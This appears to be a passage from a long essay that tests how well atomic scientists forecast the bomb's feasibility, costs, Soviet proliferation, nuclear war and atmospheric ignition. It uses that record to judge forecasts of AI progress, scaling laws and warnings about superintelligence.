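Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that atomic bombs were conceivable. So for a few months, physicists knew hardly more than an attentive newspaper reader about whether a bomb was possible. They disagreed about whether it was likely, and most thought that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, didn't think it could be done.

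### From tons to pounds

The cost of a uranium bomb depended on how much uranium-235 it needed and how much work it took to separate each kilogram. Ord points out that these two numbers are multiplied together, so great uncertainty about both meant extreme uncertainty about whether a bomb was practical.

In May 1939 Francis Perrin, who worked with Joliot-Curie, published the first estimate of the critical mass. He put it at 44 tons, or 13 tons if the uranium was surrounded by material that reflected escaping neutrons back in. A few weeks earlier, Bohr had told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough uranium-235 would take the efforts of an entire country. In his best-known phrasing, it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory".

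If a bomb had needed tons of uranium-235, Bohr would have been about right. At the end of the war, Oak Ridge was producing enough uranium-235 for one Hiroshima bomb every two months. That bomb contained about 51 kilograms of it (80% of its 64 kilograms of uranium). At that rate, producing 13 tons would have taken around forty years.

In February 1940, Frisch and Peierls used fast neutrons as the basis for estimating the critical mass of uranium-235 at "a pound or two". Peierls had published a paper on critical mass the summer before. He had worried about drawing attention to the subject, but went ahead partly because separating a useful quantity of uranium-235 seemed so improbable. Their memorandum for the British government proposed a five-kilogram bomb with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. A factory that separated a few kilograms would be expensive, but a government at war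 could consider building one.

The estimated mass fell so far because it depends on the cube of the distance a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus. If that distance is halved, a sphere with half the radius will catch as many neutrons, and it has one eighth of the mass. This also makes the estimate very sensitive to mistakes about the distance. According to Ord, the critical mass for the design used at Hiroshima was less than half of the uranium-235 in the bomb, so perhaps 25 kilograms. That makes "a pound or two" too small by a factor of roughly 25 to 50. Getting the distance wrong by a factor of three or four could produce an error that large.

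The most important forecast in this story contained a wrong number, but its conclusion held because the true figure was still hundreds of times smaller than Perrin's. Very few people did the calculation, although much of the physics was in journals that anyone could read. The American programme missed it, and the German one apparently did too. Apart from the British, only the Soviet programme is known to have worked out that a bomb needed fast neutrons.

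### Scoring the forecasts

The MAUD report of July 1941 is the best document to check, because it gave figures for nearly everything four years before the bombs fell. Ord compares them with what happened:

| | MAUD forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in each bomb | 10 kg | about 51 kg | 5 times too low |
| Explosive force (tons of TNT) | 3,600 | about 13,000 | 4 times too low |
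| Cost of the plant | $20 million | at least $870 million | more than 40 times too low |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million | 70 times too low |

The physics was better than it looks, because most of the error in the first two rows comes from the Americans using more uranium than the bomb strictly needed. Splitting every atom in ten kilograms of uranium-235 would release as much energy as about 200,000 tons of TNT, so the committee expected a little under 2% of the uranium to split, and a little over 1% did at Hiroshima.

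Even per kilogram of uranium-235, the running cost was about 14 times the British forecast. The committee had no experience to draw on when estimating costs, because nobody had ever built an isotope separation plant on that scale, whereas physicists could calculate the force of the explosion from quantities they could measure.

These errors may have helped the forecast come true. According to Wellerstein, the Americans concluded in about 1941 that reactors were probably feasible but bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort. The British report, whose cost estimate was far too low, changed Vannevar Bush's mind. Badash and colleagues suspect that history might have been different if anyone had predicted the final bill of $2 billion.

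Bush made his own forecast in late 1942, when he asked for full-scale production. He expected to spend $400 million and to have bombs around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945. The project cost five times as much and took about half a year longer. Wellerstein tells Grace that Bush's date was this close partly by coincidence, since the project did not go the way he had planned. Ord gives the project more credit for its scheduling in general. He thinks it was partly skill that the uranium and plutonium bombs, which involved completely different problems, were ready within days of each other after three years of work.

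Szilard's own forecasts were also fairly accurate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had Grace investigate whether he had really predicted a dangerous technology years ahead. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises her findings and warns that nobody had independently vetted them, credits him with three successful predictions: that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could be critical in the conflict with Germany. Only the first two are clear successes. Germany surrendered before anybody had a bomb, so the third is right only in the sense that such bombs could have been critical. He was also wrong about some practical matters. In March 1939 he thought a bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane and would have to go by boat, and he repeated the worry in the letter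 that Einstein signed that August.

### Scaling laws

In AI, the closest counterpart to the theory that let physicists calculate a critical mass is a set of formulas called scaling laws.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a great deal of text (strictly, the next word or piece of a word). Its *loss* is a measure of how badly it predicts. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation for training. In its simplest form the relationship is

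L = (C₀ / C)^α

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, C₀ is a constant, and α is about 0.05. Ten times as much computation then lowers the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by about 29%. Later versions have separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of text, plus a floor below which the loss cannot go. A company can train several small models, fit the curve, and predict the loss of a far larger one before paying for it.

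This foresight is real, and people who train models had it before the public did, but it is only about loss. When the amount of uranium passes the critical mass, a chain reaction grows, with well-known results. Nobody knows what loss a model would need to run a research programme by itself, or whether any particular loss would guarantee that it could. Loss is an average over all the words in a text, and most of those words are easy to predict, so a tiny improvement in the average can hide a large improvement on something rare and difficult.

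The formula also contains no date. It gives the expected result of a given amount of computation, but when anyone will buy that much depends on investors and chip factories. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists four ways in which models improve: training on text, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success), giving a model more computation while it works on an answer, and building better software around it so that it can act as an agent. The formula covers only the first.

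People who forecast AI abilities therefore mostly extend trends, such as trends in test scores. This method is weaker than calculating a critical mass, but outsiders can check how much of a job AI systems can do before they can do all of it, whereas a bomb does nothing until somebody has assembled enough uranium.

### How AI forecasts have done

Sceptics can point to a long history of confident forecasts about AI that failed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at reading scans within five years.

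Hinton's prediction is one of the four misses in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). In the other three, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic head Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only hit among the five forecasts settled by August 2026 was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This ratio is weak evidence, because the ledger's anonymous compilers pick the "loudest" predictions, which are presumably bolder than average. They also grade against deadlines, so a forecast that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never comes true.

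Forecasters who gave numbers in advance have done better. In a survey reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. On simple tasks using a computer, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

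The best-known forecast that overestimated the speed of AI progress is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that measurable progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as they had predicted. By July 2026, with more data, they thought 75% was closer. At those speeds, a year of progress in the scenario takes sixteen to eighteen months in reality. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

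In October 2026, Todd looked back over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had made the opposite mistake. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons you would have done pretty well by assuming that what they expected in six months would take six to 18. He says he underestimated AI too. Many readers accused him of believing company hype too readily in an article he published in March 2025, but AI progressed faster than the figures he gave there for the end of 2026.

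*AI 2027* was too fast and most other forecasts were too slow, which suggests that the truth lay between the boldest insiders and everyone else. Todd's ranking is good evidence for premise 1 as it applies to AI, since the people closest to the technology came nearest to the truth and the public was among the furthest away. But although company leaders know about unreleased models, they also have products to sell and investors to please, and anyone who always predicts rapid progress will seem accurate when progress is rapid. The test also covered only 18 months. The forecasts that Todd and the others graded were mostly about the next year or two of improvement in existing systems, much like Bush's timetable in 1942. Forecasting superintelligence requires extrapolating further, and nobody yet has a formula for how much computation it needs.

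## How well atomic scientists predicted the consequences

Testing premise 2, that insiders can foresee the harm a technology will do, requires a different kind of forecast. Atomic scientists predicted whether rivals would copy the bomb, how many countries would get one, and whether anyone would use it in another war. They made some of these predictions in secret memoranda before the first test, and many are specific enough to check against what happened.

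### Bohr's warning of an arms race

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the atomic project had got. In a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, a year before the Trinity test, he wrote of "the terrifying prospect of a future competition between nations" over the weapon. He thought that without an agreement to control it, any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". In March 1945 he added that scientists would probably soon find easier ways to make the explosive and ways to make it more powerful, which might put the bomb within reach of any large industrial country. He published long extracts from the 1944 memorandum in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

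Most of what the scientists predicted happened. Burr (2009), in an introduction to declassified documents on the 1949 Soviet test, describes the test as one of the stimuli for a 1950 American policy paper that called for massive military spending. By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with the force of about ten million tons of TNT. Groves (1945), in a memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson, had guessed that atomic bombs might ultimately reach 100,000 tons. Production also got easier. According to Ord, centrifuges, which the Manhattan Project tried and gave up on, turned out after the war to be about 50 times as efficient as other ways of separating uranium.

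Bohr was partly extrapolating from a competition that had already begun. According to Gosling, he was aware that the Russians knew about the Manhattan Project, and by 1943 they had about 20 scientists working on their own bomb. But Bohr and some of his colleagues saw that the competition would grow. Wellerstein, who was unimpressed by Szilard's patent, told Grace that Szilard, Bohr and Bush "truly were visionary" about the arms race. In September 1945 Bush warned Truman that one of the two paths open to him led to a secret arms race. He also thought the bomb would be little help in negotiations, because it was a gun the United States couldn't draw and everyone knew that.

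Other insiders expected the bomb to make the world safer. In the April 1945 memorandum quoted above, Groves told Stimson that the chances of preserving world peace would be "greatly increased" if the United States kept its lead. Neither he nor Bohr was plainly wrong, since there was an arms race but the two superpowers never fought each other directly. But a president who asked an insider in 1945 whether the bomb would bring safety or danger could have got either answer.

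Bohr was also much too hopeful about how governments would respond. He thought that they would welcome an early offer to share control, and that an understanding "could hardly fail to result". Nobody tested this. Churchill angrily rejected the idea when Bohr met him, as the CERN Courier recounts, and in September 1944 he and Roosevelt signed a note turning it down. Bohr had warned that a late offer might look like "an attempt at coercion", which is close to what the Soviet Union said about the Baruch plan in 1946. So he may have been right that delay would be fatal, but he was remarkably confident about reaching an agreement with Stalin.

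### When the Soviet Union would get the bomb

Most American insiders agreed that their monopoly would end. In April 1945, Stimson's *Memorandum discussed with the President* called this "practically certain." In September, *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* reported that the best-qualified experts expected a Soviet bomb in four to twenty years. But Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it, according to Houghton's *(W)Archives* (2014).

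Individual forecasts varied widely within this twenty-year range. All but two of the estimates below come from *How Long Until Armageddon?* by the historian Michael Gordin. Bush and his colleague James Conant made one of the other two in late 1944, as reported by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office. The other is the official American estimate, from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

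| Forecaster | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb | Error (the test was in August 1949) |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1 or 2 years too early |
| Szilard, October 1945 | perhaps 6 years | 2 years too late |
| Groves, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter" | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, 1946 | 5 years | about 2 years too late |
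| Arthur Compton, 1948 | at least 4 years, possibly after 1970 | 3 years or more too late |
| CIA, August 1949 | mid-1953 most probable | 4 years too late |

The Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago in June 1945, predicted that another country could build a bomb in three or four years, which was almost exactly right. Oppenheimer gave no number, but in 1948 he expected the Soviet Union to be without a bomb "for a long time to come". When someone read this back to him at a hearing in 1954, he said it had been a bad guess.

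Groves gave three forecasts in three months of how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb, starting at around ten years and ending at fifteen to twenty. He had asked American industrialists what the Soviets could build, and Houghton found their answers in the archives. A DuPont official said that workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let machinery "pound itself to death", and that the Soviets wouldn't live long enough to copy the plutonium works at Hanford. A vice president of Union Carbide thought they would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which pumps uranium gas through barriers, without American knowledge. Both answers had some basis, but Houghton thinks Groves wrongly assumed that the Soviets would do everything the way the Americans had.

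The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it didn't depend on a gaseous diffusion plant. The most useful estimate came from DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, who said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford if they already had the basic plans. Soviet spies were supplying a lot of such information, and the Soviets tested a bomb a little over four years after his estimate.

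On 28 November 1945, Groves told the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that he could build the bomb again from nothing in about two years, given complete authority and "freedom from interference". With interference, it might take five to ten. The next day he estimated that the Soviet Union would need fifteen to twenty years. Gordin thinks nearly everyone overlooked that Stalin had more authority and faced less interference than Groves ever did. The uranium shortage and ruined industry that Groves worried about did slow the Soviets down, but Stalin could force an impoverished country to build the bomb anyway.

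This makes the physicists' success less impressive than it looks in the table. They thought the difficult part was the physics, which Soviet scientists could obviously do, and they paid less attention to the factories. They also left out the spies, without whom the Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected it. Their estimates were good, but some of their errors may have cancelled each other out.

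The CIA's analysts did worse, even though many of them were nuclear physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the agency's director, Hillenkoetter, told Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that mid-1950 was a "remotely possible" date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most likely one. The analysts repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test and again three weeks after it, when they still didn't know it had happened.

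The analysts had good evidence that they were wrong. In early 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except extracting uranium metal from ore, and the amount implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But prewar geological surveys had indicated that the Soviet Union had too little uranium for such a programme. The analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme must be going badly. Steury suggests that people with a scientific background may have been unused to softer evidence from spies.

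The people with the most secret information were often further from the truth. Gordin also warns against reading too much into the number of people who said "five years". Some meant a first test, while others may have meant a stockpile or just the necessary knowledge. People who said five years in 1945 were also still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

### War, world government and proliferation

Many atomic scientists thought the world had only two options after Hiroshima. In October 1945 Oppenheimer said in a speech at Los Alamos that the peoples of the world "must unite, or they will perish". The article by Bethe and Seitz appeared in the 1946 book *One World or None*. According to Patterson, scientists had also advised Stimson that an atomic war following an arms race "may well mean the end of civilization". That claim is more careful because it only predicts what such a war would do, and it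 is untested because no such war has happened.

Oppenheimer said the world must unite or perish, and so far it has done neither. He set no deadline, so he could still turn out to be right, but he left out the course that governments actually took, which was to build thousands of bombs and rely on the fear of retaliation. Szilard, who supported world government at various times, came to see this possibility. As the historian Barton Bernstein describes in *Leo Szilard* (1987), by 1960 Szilard expected a stalemate in which neither side could destroy the other's missiles in a first strike. This was a good forecast, but he also wanted the superpowers to agree on rules for a limited nuclear war, in which they would attack only evacuated cities. Bernstein points out that this assumed leaders wouldn't panic and accidents wouldn't happen. Einstein had said in 1930 that Szilard tended to overestimate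 the role of rational thought in human life.

The clearest failed prediction came from C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had been a scientist and then a government official for twenty years. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a December 1960 address to American scientists, he said that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, the arms race would accelerate, and China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years. "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," he said, calling this "the certainty" as distinct from a risk.

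China did test a bomb in 1964, but no other country is known to have followed by the end of 1966. No nuclear weapon exploded outside a test between Snow's prediction and the end of 1970, and none has since. Snow's defenders can say that his condition didn't hold, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing everywhere except underground. That only partly excuses him, because France and China didn't sign, underground tests continued, and so did the arms race, which he had argued would make the explosions inevitable.

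Snow also thought that a dozen or more states could arm themselves in about six years. President Kennedy said in March 1963 that he was haunted by the thought of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were about seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb, and there are nine now. Snow may have been roughly right about how many countries could build a bomb, but many of them decided not to. Bethe and Seitz had considered how Russia, France, China, Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina might build one. The first three did. Sweden worked on a bomb and gave up, and Switzerland and Argentina never produced one.

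### What 80 years without nuclear war can show

The absence of a nuclear war is evidence that the scientists were alarmists, but how strong that evidence is depends on the risk they claimed. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰.

| Annual risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
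| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 3% | 9% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

An annual risk of 10% is therefore almost impossible to reconcile with what happened. A risk of 1% fits fairly well, even though it makes war more likely than not over a century. The record favours 1% over 10% by a factor of about 2,000, but 0.1% over 1% by a factor of only two. Someone who began by thinking that the annual risk was equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% should now give 1% about a one in three chance.

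This also explains where Snow went wrong. He said it was a "statistical truth" that if enough states made enough weapons, some would go off. That is right over a long enough period if the risk never falls towards zero, but it doesn't justify his ten-year forecast. For an explosion within ten years to be 95% likely, the annual risk would have to be about 26%. At 1% a year, the chance over ten years was a little under 10%.

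The risk was not the same every year. If it was 10% in each of the five worst years and 0.5% in the other 75, the chance of no war was still about 41%. The record therefore rules out a high risk throughout the period but allows for some very dangerous moments.

Several incidents could have led to a nuclear explosion. Less than a month after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small warning charges on a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to use it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the odds of war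 during the crisis at between one in three and even. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

It's hard to say how much these episodes should raise anyone's estimate. They show several routes to disaster, but also that something stopped each one, such as a switch or a cautious officer. If there were ten such incidents, each with a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, the world had about a 60% chance of surviving them all. If each had a 50% chance, the odds of surviving were about one in a thousand, so they can't all have been as close as the most dramatic retellings suggest.

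### Warnings that may have worked

Snow was asking for a test ban, and governments agreed to a partial one less than three years later, so the fact that what he warned of didn't happen doesn't show he was mistaken. *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) recounts how the chemist Linus Pauling spent years campaigning against testing, partly by getting scientists around the world to sign petitions. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for it. In 1960 Szilard talked to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about a telephone hotline between Moscow and Washington, and the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link in 1963.

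This defence is available for every warning that fails, because anyone can say that the harm didn't arrive because people listened. To use it fairly, we need evidence that somebody changed the thing the forecaster said was dangerous, and that the warning was part of the reason.

There is some evidence that warnings about nuclear accidents helped prevent them. In 1958 a group at RAND, an American research organisation that worked for the Air Force, studied how a weapon might go off by accident or without permission, and recommended coded locks. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. It is also reasonable to think that warnings helped limit proliferation. Kennedy qualified his forecast of 15 or 20 nuclear powers with the words "unless we are successful", and most of the countries that might have been on his list later signed a treaty promising not to build the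 bomb.

The case is weaker for war between the superpowers. Fear of retaliation may have kept the peace without the scientists' help, although their descriptions of the bomb presumably made people more afraid of it. Bohr's warning of an arms race had the best record of all the warnings, but it didn't prevent the race. He told Roosevelt and Churchill while they could still try to prevent it, and they decided not to.

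### Which kind of forecast the AI warnings are

Atomic scientists were good at physics and reasonably good at judging what rivals could build. They were worse at predicting politics and what people would do with the weapon, although they correctly predicted the arms race. That forecast may have been easier than the others, because Bohr only had to assume that a powerful state would not leave a rival as the sole owner of such a weapon. Snow's prediction of a war by 1970 depended on how particular leaders, officers and switches would behave under strain.

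Warnings that companies or countries will race to build superintelligence are like Bohr's forecast. They rely on the same simple assumption about rivals, and the history of the bomb is a reason to take them seriously. Warnings that such a race will end in war are more like Snow's forecast.

The warning that gets the most attention, that humans will lose control of AI, doesn't fit neatly into either group. It is partly a forecast about how a machine will behave, the kind of question physicists were good at, and AI researchers can experiment on existing systems. But Russell's argument that an AI will push neglected variables to extremes is reasoning about goals. Physicists could count the neutrons from fission, but nobody has a comparable way to determine whether a future system will do this badly enough to kill everyone.

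The warning also includes a forecast that people will build such a system and fail to stop it in time. Yudkowsky and Soares leave out some of this forecast by putting an "if" in their book's title. That makes their claim more technical and in one way more modest than Snow's, since he committed himself to a date. Their claim is conditional, so if governments ban superintelligence and nothing terrible happens, that outcome won't show whether they were right.

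## The calculation on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 a few physicists had to consider whether the first test of an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. This is the one case in which the bomb's builders assessed a risk that their work would directly cause human extinction, whereas Bohr and Snow were predicting what governments would do with the bomb.

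### Teller's question

In late June 1942 Oppenheimer held a conference in Berkeley, California, on the theory of the bomb. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961), the official account of Los Alamos, lists nine physicists at the conference, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. They spent much of their time on Teller's idea of using an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Teller's idea eventually led to the hydrogen bomb.

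Teller also wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse too. If the explosion fused some of them, the energy might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse more, and the reaction might spread around the world. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

Oppenheimer took a train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday in Michigan. Meanwhile, Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, worked through the problem and found that some of Teller's assumptions were unjustified. In a 1991 interview published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Bethe said he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and had quickly convinced Teller, then Oppenheimer when he returned.

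### Why the air does not burn

Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot air. But air that hot also loses energy, because its electrons have come loose from their atoms and give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. The surrounding air is transparent enough to let the X-rays escape. Fusion can therefore spread through the nitrogen in the air only if it releases energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

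Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the rates of energy loss and gain in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it is above one, the reaction dies out.

They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electron volts, the amount released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium, although other common outcomes release less. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that any two that touched would fuse. They also did a more realistic calculation, in which slower nuclei usually fail to overcome their repulsion.

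The safety factor depends strongly on temperature. In a public article written a few months before LA-602, Bethe (1946) estimated that an atomic bomb would heat the air or water around it to only about a million degrees, because the bomb's heavy casing and other inert parts absorb much of the heat. The first two rows below use his figures for the most likely reactions in heated water, and the last row uses LA-602's lowest figure for nitrogen in air.

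| | Temperature | Energy lost ÷ energy gained |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings of a 1945 bomb | about 1 million degrees | far more than 10²⁶ |
| Centre of an ordinary star | about 20 million degrees | at least 10²⁶ |
| Worst case in LA-602 | over 100 billion degrees | about 1.6 |

A margin of 1.6 is small for a calculation with this much guesswork, and Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, says the report's authors found it a bit uncomfortable. But no bomb they were considering could have produced that temperature in enough air. The helium nuclei that carry off much of the energy travel about 57 metres before they stop, so they would escape a smaller fireball without heating it. Even if all the energy went into the air, heating a sphere of that radius to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, compared with less than a kilogram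 at Hiroshima.

A bigger fireball would have another safeguard. X-rays leaving it would collide with hot electrons and carry away some of their energy, so the air would cool even faster. This is a form of Compton scattering, which Arthur Compton had discovered.

The report's conclusion is more cautious than its calculations. It says it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but it could not rule out "some other less simple mode of burning". It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

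In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Nobody told the experimenters directly why this mattered. They found that the nuclei fuse less often than assumed in LA-602.

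### How sure they were before the test

LA-602 came out 13 months after the Trinity test. Before Trinity, the project had Bethe's 1942 work and some wartime calculations by Konopinski and others. The participants later disagreed about how much these had settled.

Bethe became more emphatic with time. Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense" and said that his only worry at Trinity had been that a part he had helped design might not work. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by then and played down the earlier concern.

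Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, seems to have given conflicting accounts. According to Nautilus, his technical history says that "science and common sense" had ruled out igniting the atmosphere. But he later told Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, that no calculation before Trinity had shown the chance to be zero, and that the experimentalists would have known a calculation could be wrong anyway. Ellsberg reports this in *The Doomsday Machine*, as quoted in a blog post, *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018).

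The mathematician Richard Hamming, who worked at Los Alamos, recalled that shortly before the test a man asked him to check some arithmetic. When Hamming asked what it was for, the man said it was the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming found no mistakes in the arithmetic, but said he couldn't vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen because nobody could have done experiments at the energies involved. The man replied that he only wanted the arithmetic checked. Afterwards, as Hamming paced the corridor, a friend told him not to worry because no one would ever blame him.

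This is one man's recollection, but he was right about the missing experiments. Wiescher and Langanke say that without such data, physicists could not call ignition impossible. At the Trinity test, Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the officials in charge of the project, saw the flash last longer than he had expected and thought for an instant that the atmosphere had ignited.

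### Three in a million

According to many accounts, the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at just under three in a million and went ahead. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck had interviewed Compton, and she wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the article's statement that "Calculation proved the figures slightly less".

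That passage is Buck's paraphrase. Elsewhere she quotes Compton as saying it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. But Nautilus points out that many of her quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview really took place.

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in an article warning that a nuclear explosion might still set off a runaway reaction. Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe also said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth of the figure Dudley repeated.

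Dudley's article prompted the government to ask the Livermore weapons laboratory for a new calculation. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), by the laboratory's director, describes a model of an impossibly compact bomb with the energy of 375 million tons of TNT, in which nitrogen was made far more reactive than it is. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. A model ocean with more than 100 times the real amount of deuterium didn't burn either.

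Buck's story is hard to believe. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss, which gives a margin of safety. Turning that margin into a probability would require estimating how likely each assumption was to be wrong, and no surviving calculation is known to have done so. It would also be a strange coincidence if the calculated probability had come out just under the limit. Compton may well have named a risk he would accept, and Bethe thought Compton had never seen the calculations that reassured everyone else. The safest conclusion is that three in a million was at most Compton's threshold, not the physicists' estimate.

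### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Bethe was right that ignition is not a matter of probabilities, in the sense that either the air can burn or it can't. Later work showed that it can't. But before the test, a physicist still had to judge how likely the calculation was to be right.

The physicists' successors got a comparable calculation badly wrong nine years later. In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Ord gives the predicted force as 5 million tons of TNT, while a caption to the reprint of Bethe (1950), in *1950*, gives 6 million. The actual force was 15 million. The designers had counted on only one of the fuel's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, to react, but lithium-7 contributed more of the energy. The fallout covered a much larger area than planned.

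Ord thinks this undermines confidence in the ignition calculation. The Bravo designers had worked on their problem longer and knew more about fusion. He says a calculation with everyone's lives at stake should have less than a 1% chance of a major error.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the wartime physicists. The Bravo designers needed to predict the yield accurately, whereas the physicists of 1945 only had to know whether energy losses exceeded gains, and the losses were far greater at any temperature a bomb could produce. A bomb three times stronger than expected would not have changed the answer. But Bravo shows that a calculation can fail by leaving out a reaction, and overestimating every reaction considered, as LA-602 did, does not protect against that error.

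The total risk therefore has two parts:

total risk = (1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × *q*

Here *p* is the calculated risk, *e* is the chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and *q* is the risk if it does. Suppose *p* is three in a million, *e* is one in 1,000, and *q* is 1%. The total risk is then about 13 in a million, most of which comes from the possibility of a mistake. If *p* were one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million.

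So beyond a certain point, making the calculated risk smaller doesn't help. It helps more to reduce *e*, by having different people redo the work or by measuring what the first group had to guess. It also helps to reduce *q*, by finding a separate reason for safety that would hold even if the main argument were wrong. Bethe gave such a reason in 1946. The elements in air and water are also common in stars, and if they reacted readily at 20 million degrees, stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. This reasoning covers reactions nobody has thought of, although Bethe admitted that the temperatures inside stars are partly a matter of theory.

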